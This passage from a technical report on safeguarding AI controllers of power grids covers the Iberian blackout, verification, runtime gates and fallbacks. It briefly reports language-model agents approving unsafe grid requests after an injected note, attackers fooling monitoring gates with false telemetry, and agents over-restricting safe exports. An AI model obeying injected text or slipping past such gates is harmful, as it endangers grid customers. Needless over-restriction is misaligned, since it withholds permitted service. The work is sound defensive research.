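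In those attacks, distant generators could not send enough power to the area with the shortage. Load shedding made little difference because it disconnected customers evenly across the whole grid. Far fewer attacks succeeded when load shedding was changed to start where voltage was falling fastest.

Protection on a large grid therefore seems likely to contain most evenly spread disturbances, but concentrated ones are more dangerous. A VPP could cause a concentrated disturbance if most of its batteries are in one city, or if a utility uses it to relieve one overloaded area. None of these simulations included an AI controller. They all modelled large transmission grids, so they are weak evidence about a microgrid, which has fewer customers to disconnect and much less time to do it.

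### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Protection can also make a disturbance worse. On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel in March 2026. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* attributes the blackout to several interacting faults in voltage control, equipment settings and procedures, none of them in an AI system. The chair of ENTSO-E's board had already said that nothing in the findings indicated a cyberattack, according to IENE's *Iberian Blackout Was First Known Caused by Excessive Voltage, Report Says*.

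At 12:32:57, 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnected in Granada. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed within about a second by 928 MW across five provinces. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected. The blackout was complete at 12:33:29, according to Digital Substation, 32 seconds after the first of these losses.

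The three losses totaled about 2 GW, less than Europe's 3 GW of fast reserves. On the 300 GVA system in the earlier calculation, losing 2 GW would lower frequency by only about 0.04 Hz per second. But the main danger in Spain was high voltage, which frequency estimates do not cover.

Many Spanish renewable plants operated at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in a constant ratio to active power. For example, a plant might absorb 20 Mvar while producing 100 MW. If it cuts output to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 Mvar, however high the voltage is, and it absorbs none if it disconnects.

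On high-voltage lines, reactance is much larger than resistance, so the reactive term in the voltage formula matters most. Each plant that disconnected had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so its disconnection pushed the voltage higher and made more plants disconnect. On the street with 20 batteries, by contrast, disconnections would bring the voltage back down.

Spain also allowed its 400 kV lines to operate at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, so normal voltages could come close to the level at which generators disconnect. Many generators had protection settings that did not meet the requirements or did not suit the grid. Small systems, including household solar panels, disconnected as well.

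Automatic load shedding then operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers helps when generation is short, but it also reduces the flow on the lines, which tends to raise voltage.

Too little automation was also part of the problem. Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to connect them manually. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use, and operators had no time to connect the rest. According to EPRI (2025), a US research institute, Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that capability.

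The grid had also met the N-1 rule that morning, according to Digital Substation. The rule covers the loss of one major component, so meeting it did not guarantee that the grid could survive a series of disconnections, each making the next more likely.

The blackout is relevant to AI controllers because these controllers can quickly change the output of many devices. ENTSO-E found that some plants with a fixed power factor changed output so fast that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching equipment on or off. According to Enlit, the final report warns that rapid changes, such as a cut in solar output after prices turn negative, put stress on the grid. A price-following VPP could cause a similar change whether it used a simple rule or a learned policy.

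pv magazine reports that the panel recommended replacing fixed power factors with active voltage control. A plant could then absorb more reactive power when voltage rose, even if a controller had just cut its active power. The investigators could not explain every disconnection, partly because some fault records were missing.

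## Testing a controller before it is put in charge

An operator can find many of these failures before a controller commands any equipment, provided the tests cover more than the written requirements. Verification checks whether the controller meets its specification, validation checks whether the specification suits the real grid, and security testing checks whether the controller still works when someone attacks it.

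A controller can pass verification and fail the other two checks. On the street described earlier, with 20 batteries of 5 kW each, the voltage rise reaches its 5% limit when the batteries together export 80 kW. An engineer therefore specifies that total reported export must never exceed 80 kW. In every test the controller lets 16 batteries export and holds back the other four, so it passes verification.

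If the utility's records are out of date and the cable's resistance is really 0.125 ohms, not 0.1, the voltage rises by 6.25% at 80 kW. The controller then fails validation, although it did exactly what the engineer asked. If the records are right but an intruder makes four of the exporting batteries report zero, the controller counts 60 kW and switches on the last four. The true export is then 100 kW and the voltage again rises by 6.25%, so the controller fails the security test even though the reported total never exceeds 80 kW.

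### From recorded data to live equipment

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with partners in six other countries, recommends that operators start with quick, simplified tests on dedicated equipment and then move to more realistic systems. It recommends putting the AI into production only after "sufficient testing", but does not define how much is sufficient.

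The easiest test uses held-out data. This works well for a forecaster, because testers can compare its predictions with the demand that meters recorded. It works less well for a controller, because the records only show the results of the old controller's actions. If the old controller charged the battery when the new one would have discharged it, the records don't show what would have happened next. Two years of records may also contain no unplanned islanding, so testers have to add rare events themselves.

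Testing on held-out scenarios in a simulator avoids the first problem. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a controller that completed 189 of 208 such scenarios in a grid-control competition that included attacks. The controller relied mainly on conventional optimisation, and its learned components brought no detectable benefit. If the scenarios were a random sample, the 19 failures suggest a true failure rate of about 6% to 14%. That range applies only to similar scenarios, and according to the paper, the test covered only one network and one pattern of attack.

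Testers can simulate thousands of blackouts without harming anyone, but a simulation can't show the effects of anything its builders left out. Mukherjee, Hossain and colleagues (2023) used two simulators to address this in *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies in a simplified simulator to restore the voltage in three linked microgrids after an attacker tampers with inverter settings. Because the simplified equations can miss fast changes, they tested the policies again in a detailed simulator that advanced in steps of 50 microseconds. When the attack lowered the voltage settings of all three inverters that support the microgrids' voltage, the system lost stability without the learned policies but stayed within bounds with them.

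Mukherjee and colleagues call the second test "hardware-in-the-loop", although the inverters were simulated and the policies ran as an ordinary Python program. In the stricter sense, engineers connect the controller they plan to install to a computer that simulates the grid in real time. The controller reads simulated voltages as if they were real, and its commands change the simulated grid. This exposes slow processors, late messages and wrong settings. At Hornsdale, a simulated fall in frequency would have exposed the wrong droop setting.

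A hardware-in-the-loop test of one day's operation takes a day, so engineers can test only a limited number of events. The simulated part can also be wrong. If the utility's records give the wrong resistance for a cable, the simulator will probably use that figure.

In shadow operation, the new controller receives live telemetry, and the operator records its recommendations without carrying them out. Real data reveal missing readings, mixed-up units and customers left out of the simulations. The controller does not need to be able to send commands, which fits CISA's preference for sending data out of a control network without giving the AI lasting access to that network.

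Shadow operation is a limited test because the grid never responds to the new controller's advice. Suppose the new controller recommends emptying a battery at six o'clock, but the existing controller leaves it full. From seven, the new controller's advice for the rest of the evening is based on a charge level that its own decisions would not have produced. A long shadow trial can therefore provide very little evidence about how the controller handles the consequences of its own decisions.

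A staged release provides that evidence while limiting the damage. If a new controller on the 1 MVA island described earlier commands only 10 kW at first, losing that 10 kW makes frequency fall by about 0.25 Hz per second. This is a twentieth of the rate in that example, so the other batteries have far more time to respond.

A rollout in small stages can miss problems that appear only at scale. If the first 20 batteries are on 20 different streets, each raises its own street's voltage by about 0.3%, and the 6.25% rise appears only when many batteries are on the same street. An operator can reduce this risk by putting one early stage entirely on a weak street, with a technician ready to disconnect the batteries. But no small pilot will show what happens when thousands of batteries respond to the same price.

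### Proving a limit for every input

All of these tests cover only some of the possible inputs. Formal verification instead calculates a range that contains every output a neural network could produce from a given set of inputs. *Smart Grid Security* (2024) applies this to a learned agent that defends a grid against attacks. The agent passes if the range contains no unsafe outputs.

A network with two neurons is enough to show the method. Let *x* be the voltage reading, in percent above normal, and *P* the power that a group of batteries exports, in kilowatts:

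*h*₁ = max(0, 5 − *x*)

*h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)

*P* = 20 + 10*h*₁ − 8*h*₂

Suppose the reading can be anywhere from −5 to 5, and the export limit is 80 kW. Then *h*₁ lies between 0 and 10, and *h*₂ between 0 and 5. The quickest upper bound combines the highest *h*₁ with the lowest *h*₂, which gives 20 + 100 − 0, or 120 kW, which is over the limit. That combination is impossible, because *h*₁ reaches 10 only when *x* is −5, and *h*₂ is then 5, so the bound is too loose to show whether the controller can exceed the limit.

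Splitting the range at zero, where *h*₂ switches on, gives the network's maximum output. From −5 to 0, the formula simplifies to *P* = 70 − 2*x*, which is at most 80. From 0 to 5, it becomes *P* = 70 − 10*x*, which is at most 70. The output therefore never exceeds 80 kW in this range, even for readings that nobody tested.

The proof holds only for that range and those parameters. A false reading of −10 would make the network export 90 kW. If retraining changed the −8 to −7, the maximum within the original range would rise to 85 kW.

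Modern verification tools work similarly on bigger networks. They bound each neuron's output between straight lines and split the problem into pieces where those bounds are too loose. Each extra neuron can double the number of pieces, so a tool may run out of time before reaching an answer.

### Verification on larger grids

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis presented what they believed was the first framework for verifying neural networks in power systems in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019). Their largest test grid had 162 nodes. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues reached 793 nodes in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), with networks that replace a power-flow optimiser and predict the voltage at every node. They trained some of these networks in the usual way and others with an added penalty on the worst violation that the verification tool could not rule out.

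The table gives the largest violation of a voltage limit, as a percentage of nominal voltage:

| Nodes | Penalty training: worst in 5,000 tests | Penalty training: proved upper bound | Usual training: proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0% | 13% | 344% |
| 118 | 2% | 38% | 132% |
| 300 | 8% | 37% | 273% |
| 793 | 5% | 35% | 5,300% |

For the largest grid, the true worst case after penalty training lies between 5%, which a test produced, and 35%, the proven upper bound. The penalty is a large improvement and lengthened training on that grid by only about 42%. But "verified" here means only that the network's worst case has a known bound, and a voltage 35% outside its limit would be dangerous.

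The bounds also depend on assumptions that matter for local grids. Giraud and colleagues considered demand between 60% and 100% of its nominal level, which leaves out sunny afternoons when homes draw very little and rooftop panels push the voltage up. They also assumed steady conditions, with no limits on how fast generators change their output. The voltages are the neural network's predictions. On the 793-node grid, those predictions implied active power demand at individual nodes that was wrong by about 15% on average, so the real voltages could differ.

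A second design in the same experiments avoided that mismatch by predicting generator settings and leaving the other voltages to a conventional solver. The tool could not analyze the solver's repeated calculations, so it could prove limits only for the generators. An operator may have to choose between a network whose output matches demand exactly and one whose voltages a tool can check.

Limiting each command does not prove that the system is stable, because the effect of one command changes the next. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to check stability by finding an energy-like quantity and proving that it falls as the controlled system moves, from any starting point in a region. This is harder for large systems. *Neural-Analytica Energy Functions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026) proposes formal proof for small grids, starting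 at six nodes, but only sampling for those with 50 or more.

A mathematical proof can cover attacks as well as ordinary conditions. *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks* (Pantazis, Boelen and Chong, 2026) derives conditions under which voltages stay within their limits despite false readings and altered commands. The simulated network had only five customers and used conventional droop control, not AI. The guarantee holds for every attack up to an assumed size, so its value depends on whether real attacks would stay within that size.

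Verification software can be wrong too. Duong points out in slides for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that these tools usually supply no evidence when they declare a network safe, although they do supply the input that caused a violation when they find one. Researchers have found several tools that declared unsafe networks safe. The annual competition for these tools deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Its organisers still call verification an open problem (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

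Many tools for verifying neural networks calculate with exact numbers, but the computer running the network rounds them. A result very close to a limit can therefore change from safe to unsafe. Engineers can allow for this by leaving a margin, for example by proving a maximum of 79 kW when the limit is 80 kW.

### Programs that search for failures

When testers cannot obtain a proof, they can use software to search for the worst inputs. Neal, Dagdougui and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Penetration Testing of a Microgrid Control Algorithm*, trained a program to raise the costs of a simulated microgrid with three houses, solar panels and a battery. The controller was a conventional optimiser with perfect forecasts. The program could change only the battery charge reported to the controller.

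Through trial and error, the program learned to report that the battery was nearly empty. The controller then bought power instead of using the energy it had stored. Over 48 hours, costs rose by between 9% and 348%, depending on the battery's initial charge and how much the program could alter the report. The largest increase was only from $1.06 to $4.75. Part of that increase was not a real loss, because the attacked battery stayed full and the calculation gave no credit for the energy left in it.

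Neal and colleagues admit that the winning strategy may seem obvious. The approach should be more useful on a microgrid with dozens of inputs, where an engineer could not guess the worst combination.

More recent work uses optimisation to direct the search. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) tests neural networks that choose which power lines to switch off when wildfire risk is high. The method searches for the demand and risk levels at which the network's choices cut off the most customers, even after the generators have adjusted as well as they can. On simulated grids of up to 118 nodes, it always found a worse case than random sampling did.

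A search like this finds only a lower bound on the possible harm, because it may miss worse attacks. In the earlier experiment by Shereen and colleagues, for example, the attacks tailored to the learned controllers were not the most damaging.

### What the technical standards cover

The main technical standards for microgrids and DERs come from IEEE, an engineering association. IEEE 2030.7, published in 2017, specifies what a microgrid controller must do. It must dispatch the microgrid's devices, whether the microgrid is connected to the main grid or islanded, and manage planned and unplanned islanding, reconnection and restarting after a blackout. IEEE 2030.8, from 2018, sets out how to test those functions. For example, a tester might disconnect the microgrid from the main grid without warning and check whether voltage and frequency stay within their limits.

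These standards describe functions and leave the design open, so a neural network could pass the same tests as a conventional program. This is sensible, but neither standard specifies how to check training data, how many successful trials are needed to support a given failure rate, or which tests to repeat after retraining.

IEEE 1547-2018 sets requirements for DERs where they connect to the local grid. For example, they must stay connected through certain voltage and frequency disturbances, be able to help regulate voltage, and stop supplying an accidental island within two seconds. The standard allows for new checks after a device's software or firmware changes. Retraining an aggregator's forecasting model doesn't trigger these checks because the model runs elsewhere, but retraining may change the commands that thousands of devices receive.

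The accompanying security guide, IEEE 1547.3 (2023), recommends but does not require measures in areas such as access control, network design and recovery from an attack. Following it would make forged commands much harder to send, but a properly secured inverter will still carry out a bad command from its own aggregator's model.

CISA confirms that the gap is general, noting that international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than industrial control. Until that changes, buyers have to write retraining tests into their contracts. This may be difficult for small utilities, which Stewart and colleagues report often lack the bargaining power to make a supplier adjust its product. Legal obligations are covered later.

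### How many trials are enough

If a controller fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the operator needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

Supporting a claim that a controller fails in fewer than one in 100 trials takes about 300 trials without a failure, and a claim of fewer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. If one trial fails, the total required rises to about 4.7/*p*, where *p* is the claimed limit on the failure rate.

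Few field records are that long. The WattSmart batteries helped rebalance frequency 153 times in about 14 months. Even if every response succeeded, that record would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 2%. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 would take more than 20 years at the same pace. Small experiments have the same problem. In Xia's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 approved none of the 29 unsafe requests that came with a misleading note, but its true approval rate could still be nearly 10%.

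A scheduler that decides every 15 minutes makes about 3,000 decisions in a month, but they are not independent trials, because most follow closely from the one before. A test run in a mild October also doesn't show how the scheduler handles a heatwave. The formula doesn't apply to attacks either, because attackers choose the inputs most likely to cause a failure instead of drawing them at random.

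After a controller is retrained, its trials have to start again from zero because the earlier ones measured the old model's failure rate. An operator that retrains monthly and wants to claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 needs 3,000 new trials every month.

A slightly retrained model can reasonably be given some credit for its predecessor's test record. The operator can test how much by running both versions through the same scenarios and examining every difference. Agreement in 99.9% of cases is weak reassurance if the remaining 0.1% are the emergencies. Simulated trials and some proofs can be repeated overnight, but shadow operation and staged release take months. Operators therefore have reason to retrain less often, and to put the most important limits in a separate check whose test record remains valid when the model changes.

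## Checking decisions during operation and falling back safely

Tests before release cannot cover every situation a controller will face, so an operator also needs ways to stop a bad command while the grid is running. A runtime gate outside the AI controller checks each action and approves or blocks it before any device carries it out. A simple, already tested fallback controller takes over when the gate blocks the AI controller or the operator stops trusting it. Limits programmed into each device restrict what any command can make it do. A device that loses contact with the platform can return to local droop control, which needs no communication network.

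### One command through the four layers

On the street described earlier, 20 home batteries share a cable, and the voltage rise reaches its 5% limit when they export a combined 80 kW. Suppose an AI controller orders each battery to export 8 kW, or 160 kW in total. The gate calculates that the voltage would rise by 10% and blocks the command. The fallback controller then applies a fixed evening schedule of 3 kW per battery, which raises the voltage by 3.75%.

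Suppose an error in the gate's records makes it approve the command. Each inverter's settings cap its output at 5 kW and its rate of increase at 1 kW a minute. The street reaches 80 kW after four minutes and levels off at 100 kW, with the voltage 6.25% above normal. The limits make the violation smaller and slower but cannot prevent it, because an inverter has no information about its neighbours. Culler and colleagues recommend building such limits into the inverter's firmware or a local controller, where they still apply if an intruder takes over the platform.

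If the operator sees the voltage rising and cuts the platform's link to the street, each inverter switches to a droop rule. It exports 5 kW, minus 1 kW for every 1% that the voltage at its own terminals is above normal. The street's voltage settles at 2.8% above normal, with each battery exporting 2.2 kW. Droop usually responds to frequency, but *Cyber-Resilient Controllers for Smart Distribution Grid Control Layers* (2025) explains that voltage is the better signal on low-voltage cables, whose high resistance makes voltage depend mainly on active power.

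Droop control alone would have kept this street within its limit all evening. But it doesn't account for prices, forecasts or the charge a household needs for tomorrow, so operators still want another controller above it.

### Handing over in time

A gate has to switch to the fallback controller before a violation occurs, because the fallback needs some room to recover. Engineers in aviation and other fields have studied a design for this called "simplex architecture", in which a monitor checks an unproven main controller and hands over to a proven backup. In an aircraft example from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

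Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, applied the idea to a neural network that controls a solar inverter's voltage, with conventional droop as the fallback. They first found a function *h* of the microgrid's state that is negative in every unsafe state. They also proved that once *h* is positive, droop control keeps it from going negative. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the gate predicts what *h* would be one step later if the inverter carried out the network's proposed action *u* in the current state *x*. It hands over to droop if

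*ĥ*(*x*, *u*) − *λ*(*u*) ≤ 0

where *ĥ* is the prediction and *λ* is the largest error it could contain. If *h* is now 0.10, the action would lower it by 0.07 and the largest error is 0.02, the result is 0.01 and the network stays in control. If the action would lower *h* by 0.09, the result is −0.01 and droop takes over. The gate also hands over when the microgrid is close to the edge of the range for which the error bound holds.

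The microgrid ran on a real-time simulator, and the neural network ran on a separate computer. Damare and colleagues tested the gate with a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the gate switched at 492.1 volts, about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have exceeded the 494.4-volt limit, so it let the main controller run almost as long as possible. This matters because the neural network performed better than droop control in ordinary use. In the simplest of three set-ups, it brought the voltage to its target in 68 milliseconds, compared with 102 for droop.

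The researchers also searched 100,000 starting conditions in each set-up for ones that would make the network break the voltage limit. They found five to eight per set-up, and the gate prevented a violation in every case. However, the proof depends on an accurate mathematical model of the microgrid and on measurements that show its true state.

### A gate that shares the controller's false data

In a local grid, the gate often has no better information about the grid's true state than the controller does, because both may rely on the same telemetry, voltage estimates and cable records. If false telemetry makes a dangerous request appear safe in this shared data, the gate's agreement with the controller adds no protection.

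Xia measured this effect in a simulation of the 123-node network, with 26 solar systems that could produce 8.13 MW in total. Groups of two to five systems requested to export more power. Xia sized each of the 1,654 requests so that the highest voltage would be close to the limit of 105% of nominal. Half of the requests were unsafe.

The conventional gate estimated the present voltages, used a network model to predict how much each request would raise them, and ran residual tests to detect bad data. With accurate data, it approved 3% of unsafe requests. When Xia simulated an attacker who controlled the telemetry from all 26 solar systems and knew the operator's model, the gate approved 95% of unsafe requests. The residual tests missed most of these attacks because there were few other measurements to check the solar readings against.

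Xia's alternative takes voltage readings from customers' smart meters, which report through a separate channel. It approves a request only if, at each of four meters,

*y* + Δ*v* ≤ *V*ₘₐₓ

where *y* is the meter reading, Δ*v* is the predicted rise and *V*ₘₐₓ is the voltage limit. Suppose the true voltage at a house is 103.4% of nominal and the request would raise it by 2 points, to 105.4%. False telemetry has lowered the estimate to 102.8%, so the conventional gate predicts 104.8% and approves. The meter reads 103.4%, so the independent check arrives at 105.4% and rejects the request.

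The gate picks the four places with the largest predicted voltage rise, rather than the highest estimated voltage, because an attacker can hide a high voltage by lowering the estimate. When Xia chose meters by estimated voltage, unsafe approvals rose from 3.2% to 15%. The full gate, which adds a small trial described below, approved 3.1% of unsafe requests under the attack, and none of those exceeded the limit by more than half a percentage point.

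Meter error, which has a standard deviation of about 0.3%, also caused the gate to reject 22% of safe requests when the data were otherwise accurate. If a request would bring the voltage to 104.7% but the meter reads 0.4 points too high, the gate calculates 105.1% and rejects it. Each extra meter adds another chance of such an error. Increasing the number of meters from one to 16 cut the share of unsafe requests approved under attack from 19% to 0.2%, but raised the share of safe requests rejected from 11% to 37%.

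The 22% would be much lower in everyday operation, because Xia chose only requests within one percentage point of the limit. The meter check rejected 56% of the safe requests within a quarter of a point of the limit, but only 1% of those more than three-quarters of a point away. An operator could therefore use the meter check only for requests close to the limit. Reading meters on demand takes minutes, which is fast enough for scheduling solar exports but too slow for secondary or primary control.

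### Margins, repeated readings and better estimates

An operator might prefer a cheaper remedy, and Xia compared several:

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, false telemetry | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase records | Safe requests rejected, accurate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with bad-data detection | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Conventional, limit lowered by 0.5 points | 71% | 13% | 51% |
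| Conventional, limit lowered by 1 point | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| New readings from the solar systems' own channel | 82% | 29% | 18% |
| Smart meters and a small trial | 3.1% | 12% | 22% |

A safety margin does little against an attacker who knows its size, because the attacker can lower the estimate a little further. But when the attacker controlled only the telemetry of the systems making the request, a margin of half a point cut unsafe approvals from 39% to zero, though it still blocked half of the safe requests near the limit.

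Asking the solar systems for new readings fails when an attacker controls the channel, because the attacker can return the same false values. When the problem was an error in the operator's records and nobody was falsifying telemetry, new readings were nearly as useful as smart meters.

Xia also fed the same four meter readings into the state estimator, recalculated the voltages, and adjusted the estimator-based gate and the direct meter check to reject a similar share of safe requests. Under attack, the gate approved 31.9% of unsafe requests, compared with 8.4% for the meter check. The estimator calculates the best overall fit to all its readings, and the four true readings were included with many false ones. The true readings typically removed only 16% of the attack's effect at the metered points. In the earlier example, that would raise the estimate from 102.8% to 102.9%, and the gate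 would still approve the request.

Giving the solar telemetry far less weight brought the estimator down to 10.4%, which is not reliably different from 8.4%. But the operator has to decide in advance which channel to distrust. This version did better than the meter check when only one aggregator's telemetry was false, because the estimator still had many accurate readings.

Attacks adapted to the independent gate got about 20% of unsafe requests through, far fewer than got past the ordinary estimator. This shows that the gate's predictions also need trustworthy inputs.

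These figures all come from snapshots of one simulated network, not from continuous operation, so the exact percentages will not carry over to a real street. The meter check works because one independent reading overrides the estimate instead of being averaged with it, and that reason applies more generally.

### Errors in the gate's own records

Incorrect records can make a gate wrong even without an attack. Local networks carry power on three sets of wires, called phases, and a home solar system usually connects to one of them. If the records list the wrong phase, the gate predicts a voltage rise on a phase that the request will hardly affect and misses the rise on the phase the system is connected to.

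With one such error in the records, the conventional gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. Smart meters alone reduced this to 28%. They are a less independent check here because the operator uses the same records to identify each meter's phase. The small trial is more useful here. The gate first allows a quarter or half of the request and compares the actual voltage rise with the prediction. If half the request should raise the voltage by 1 point and the meter shows 0.2, something in the records is probably wrong. Meters and the trial together reduced unsafe approvals to 12%. In most of the remaining failures, the trial used only a quarter of the request, and its effect was hard to distinguish from meter noise.

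*TwinGridShield*, Rafy's gate for language-model agents, similarly depends on its records. It calculates the power flows that each command would cause on a simulated 14-node grid and blocks commands that would overload a line, cut off part of the network or break another limit. In the simulated attacks described earlier, the gate let through none of the 421 unsafe actions, while a filter that looked for suspicious text let through 210.

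The zero is limited evidence that the gate works, because Rafy used the same model to decide which actions were unsafe and to block them. In the more informative test, the gate's records overstated how much power the lines could carry. The gate approved 30% of unsafe actions when the lines could carry 20% less than recorded, and 10% when they could carry 5% less. For example, if the records rate a line at 100 MW but it can carry only 80 MW, the gate will accept a command that puts 90 MW on it.

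Errors of up to 20% in the measured loads did less harm than overstated line ratings: 5.6% of unsafe actions were approved. The load errors partly cancelled out because some loads were higher than measured and others lower, whereas overstated ratings all err in the dangerous direction. Rafy suggests using conservative ratings and checking the age of measurements, although this would block more safe commands.

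### Language-model agents with and without a gate

An injected note and wrong phase records each led some of Xia's agents to approve unsafe requests. With the independent gate applied to their decisions, none of 261 unsafe requests under false telemetry caused a violation, but one of 69 did when phase records were wrong.

In a further test, two of the models could call the gate as a tool and did so in 93% to 100% of cases. Making the call compulsory did not reduce violations, because the gate had approved nearly all the requests that caused them. The agents were also more cautious than necessary. Without a gate, they allowed only 68% to 76% of the export sought in safe requests, while the gate combined with a simple program that treated the estimate as correct allowed 96%.

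### Controllers that withstand false commands

A gate can only stop commands that pass through it, and an intruder may reach an inverter by another route. Some researchers therefore design the controller nearest the device to keep working when it receives false instructions.

Jamali, Sadabadi and colleagues (2024), in *Resilient-by-Design Control for in Situ Primary Controller*, considered an attacker who uses a firmware update to corrupt the signals that switch an inverter's current. Their controller uses extra internal variables to counteract the corruption without first having to detect the attack. This is valuable because they estimate that the time available for a response is 0.5 to 5 milliseconds. Their tests, in simulation and on laboratory hardware, did not involve AI.

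*Decentralized Attack-Resilient CLF-Based Control of Nonlinear DC Microgrids under FDI Attacks* (Rajabinezhad, Abdirash and colleagues, 2026) simulates another conventional design, this one for direct-current microgrids. Each device calculates its own correction without information from the whole microgrid, and the system stays stable even when the false signal keeps growing exponentially. A real converter could counteract such a signal only within its hardware limits.

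Mukherjee and colleagues tested learned policies that add a correction to each inverter's voltage setting in three linked microgrids. If an attacker lowers the setting by 5%, the ideal correction raises it by 5%. They trained the policies on seven attack scenarios and then tested them on 300 in simulation, and the voltage recovered well in most. The policies infer the correction from voltages measured at the inverters, which the simulated attacker did not alter. False voltage readings might therefore make the policies add a harmful correction to a correct setting.

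*Cyber-Resilient Controllers* combines a learned check with a conventional fallback. A small neural network beside a battery compares each power command with the frequency and voltage measured on site. In one simulation, the battery was delivering 80 kW when the grid's frequency fell, and it then received a false command to absorb 120 kW. Obeying would have taken 200 kW from a grid already short of power, while disconnecting the battery would have taken 80 kW. The neural network rejected the command and the battery switched to droop control, which increased its output. The network correctly classified more than 98% of test commands, but the researchers had generated the false ones themselves, and a subtler command might be harder to recognise.

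### When falling back does harm

Blocking a command is safe only if doing nothing is safe. When Xia's gate wrongly rejects a request, some solar power goes to waste. If a gate wrongly blocks a battery from discharging in an islanded microgrid that is short of power, the frequency may collapse. An islanded microgrid therefore needs both a gate and a fallback controller that acts when the gate blocks a command.

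Occasional false alarms matter little in a large fleet if they are independent. If 1% of a VPP's 20,000 batteries wrongly reject a command, and each battery supplies 5 kW, the VPP loses 1 MW of its 100 MW. But if every battery uses the same detector, conditions missing from the detector's training data may cause them all to reject the same correct command, and the VPP loses the full 100 MW.

The handover itself can also disturb a grid. If a battery is supplying 200 kW to the 1 MVA island described earlier and the fallback controller starts from zero, frequency will begin to fall at 5 Hz per second, as it would after a generator failure. The fallback controller should instead start from the battery's present output and change it gradually. But a battery that can change its output by only 1 kW a minute cannot help in a sudden shortage, so it makes sense to apply the rate limit to commands from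 the network and leave local droop free to respond quickly.

Switching back raises a different problem. In the traditional simplex design, the fallback controller stays in charge permanently once it has taken over, according to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. This is safe but gives up the benefits of the main controller after a single alarm. Returning too early can make control pass rapidly back and forth. Damare and colleagues let the neural network return only when

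*h* ≥ *m* × *η* × |d*h*/d*t*|

where *η* is the length of a time step and *m* is a number the engineer chooses. At its present rate of change, *h* would then take at least *m* steps to reach zero. With *m* between 2 and 4, droop stayed in control for an average of 7 to 19 steps, or a few hundredths of a second. A VPP that changes its schedule every 15 minutes could reasonably wait much longer.

A fallback that seldom runs can also have a fault that goes unnoticed, like the wrong droop setting at Hornsdale, so operators need to test it regularly, as they would a backup generator.

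Fallbacks for lost communications are already in use. The Victorian Government's *Emergency backstop industry guide* explains that when a solar inverter in that Australian state loses its connection, it slowly reduces its exports to a preset limit, then returns to normal once reconnected. Even where an aggregator runs the system, the fallback must be at each site so that it works if the aggregator's platform fails. These rules apply whether or not AI chooses the commands. According to the Clean Energy Council's *CSIP-AUS inverters*, version 1.2 of the communication standard behind the rules was due to become mandatory in Victoria on 1 November 2026, and New South Wales plans to phase it in from late 2026.

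A safe fallback may still waste energy. SMA's manual page *Fallback behavior in the event of communication failure to the energy meter* describes a controller that loses contact with the meter at a site's grid connection. The controller then passes any limit straight to the inverters without accounting for the site's own consumption. Suppose a house uses 3 kW and may export 1.5 kW. While the controller can read the meter, the panels can produce 4.5 kW. If it loses contact, it might hold them to 1.5 kW, and the house would have to buy the other 1.5 kW it needs.

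The same response at many sites can cause problems for the grid. If 100,000 homes are each exporting 5 kW when a manufacturer's cloud fails, and their exports drop to 1.5 kW each, the grid loses 350 MW. If the drop is spread over ten minutes, the grid loses 35 MW a minute, which other power stations can probably cover. If every inverter disconnected instead, the grid would lose 500 MW at once.

Something similar may have contributed to the Iberian blackout, in which AI had no known part. In the 57 seconds before the first large loss of generation, Spain lost 208 MW of smaller wind and solar plants, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Net demand on local grids also rose by about 317 MW. Rooftop solar systems disconnecting, customers using more power, or both could explain that rise.

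Inverter manufacturers' data showed that many small solar systems disconnected because of high voltage on the day of the Iberian blackout. Such systems can disconnect even when voltage on the main transmission lines is within limits, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. Each disconnection protected an inverter from a local problem but left the rest of the grid with less generation. The expert panel recommended reviewing protection settings and requiring equipment, especially small systems, to stay connected through higher voltages, pv magazine reports.

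Recovery needs the same care, because when the cloud in the earlier example comes back, 100,000 inverters could add 350 MW as suddenly as they might have removed it. A random delay at each site, like the one in British car chargers, would stagger their return without relying on the cloud that has just failed.

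## Human oversight and legal responsibility

People can approve each of an AI controller's actions before it happens, supervise the controller and step in when something looks wrong, or set limits in advance and review the results later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes these positions as in the loop, on the loop and over the loop. Approving each action gives a person the most control, but it is slow and tends to become rubber-stamping when there are many decisions.

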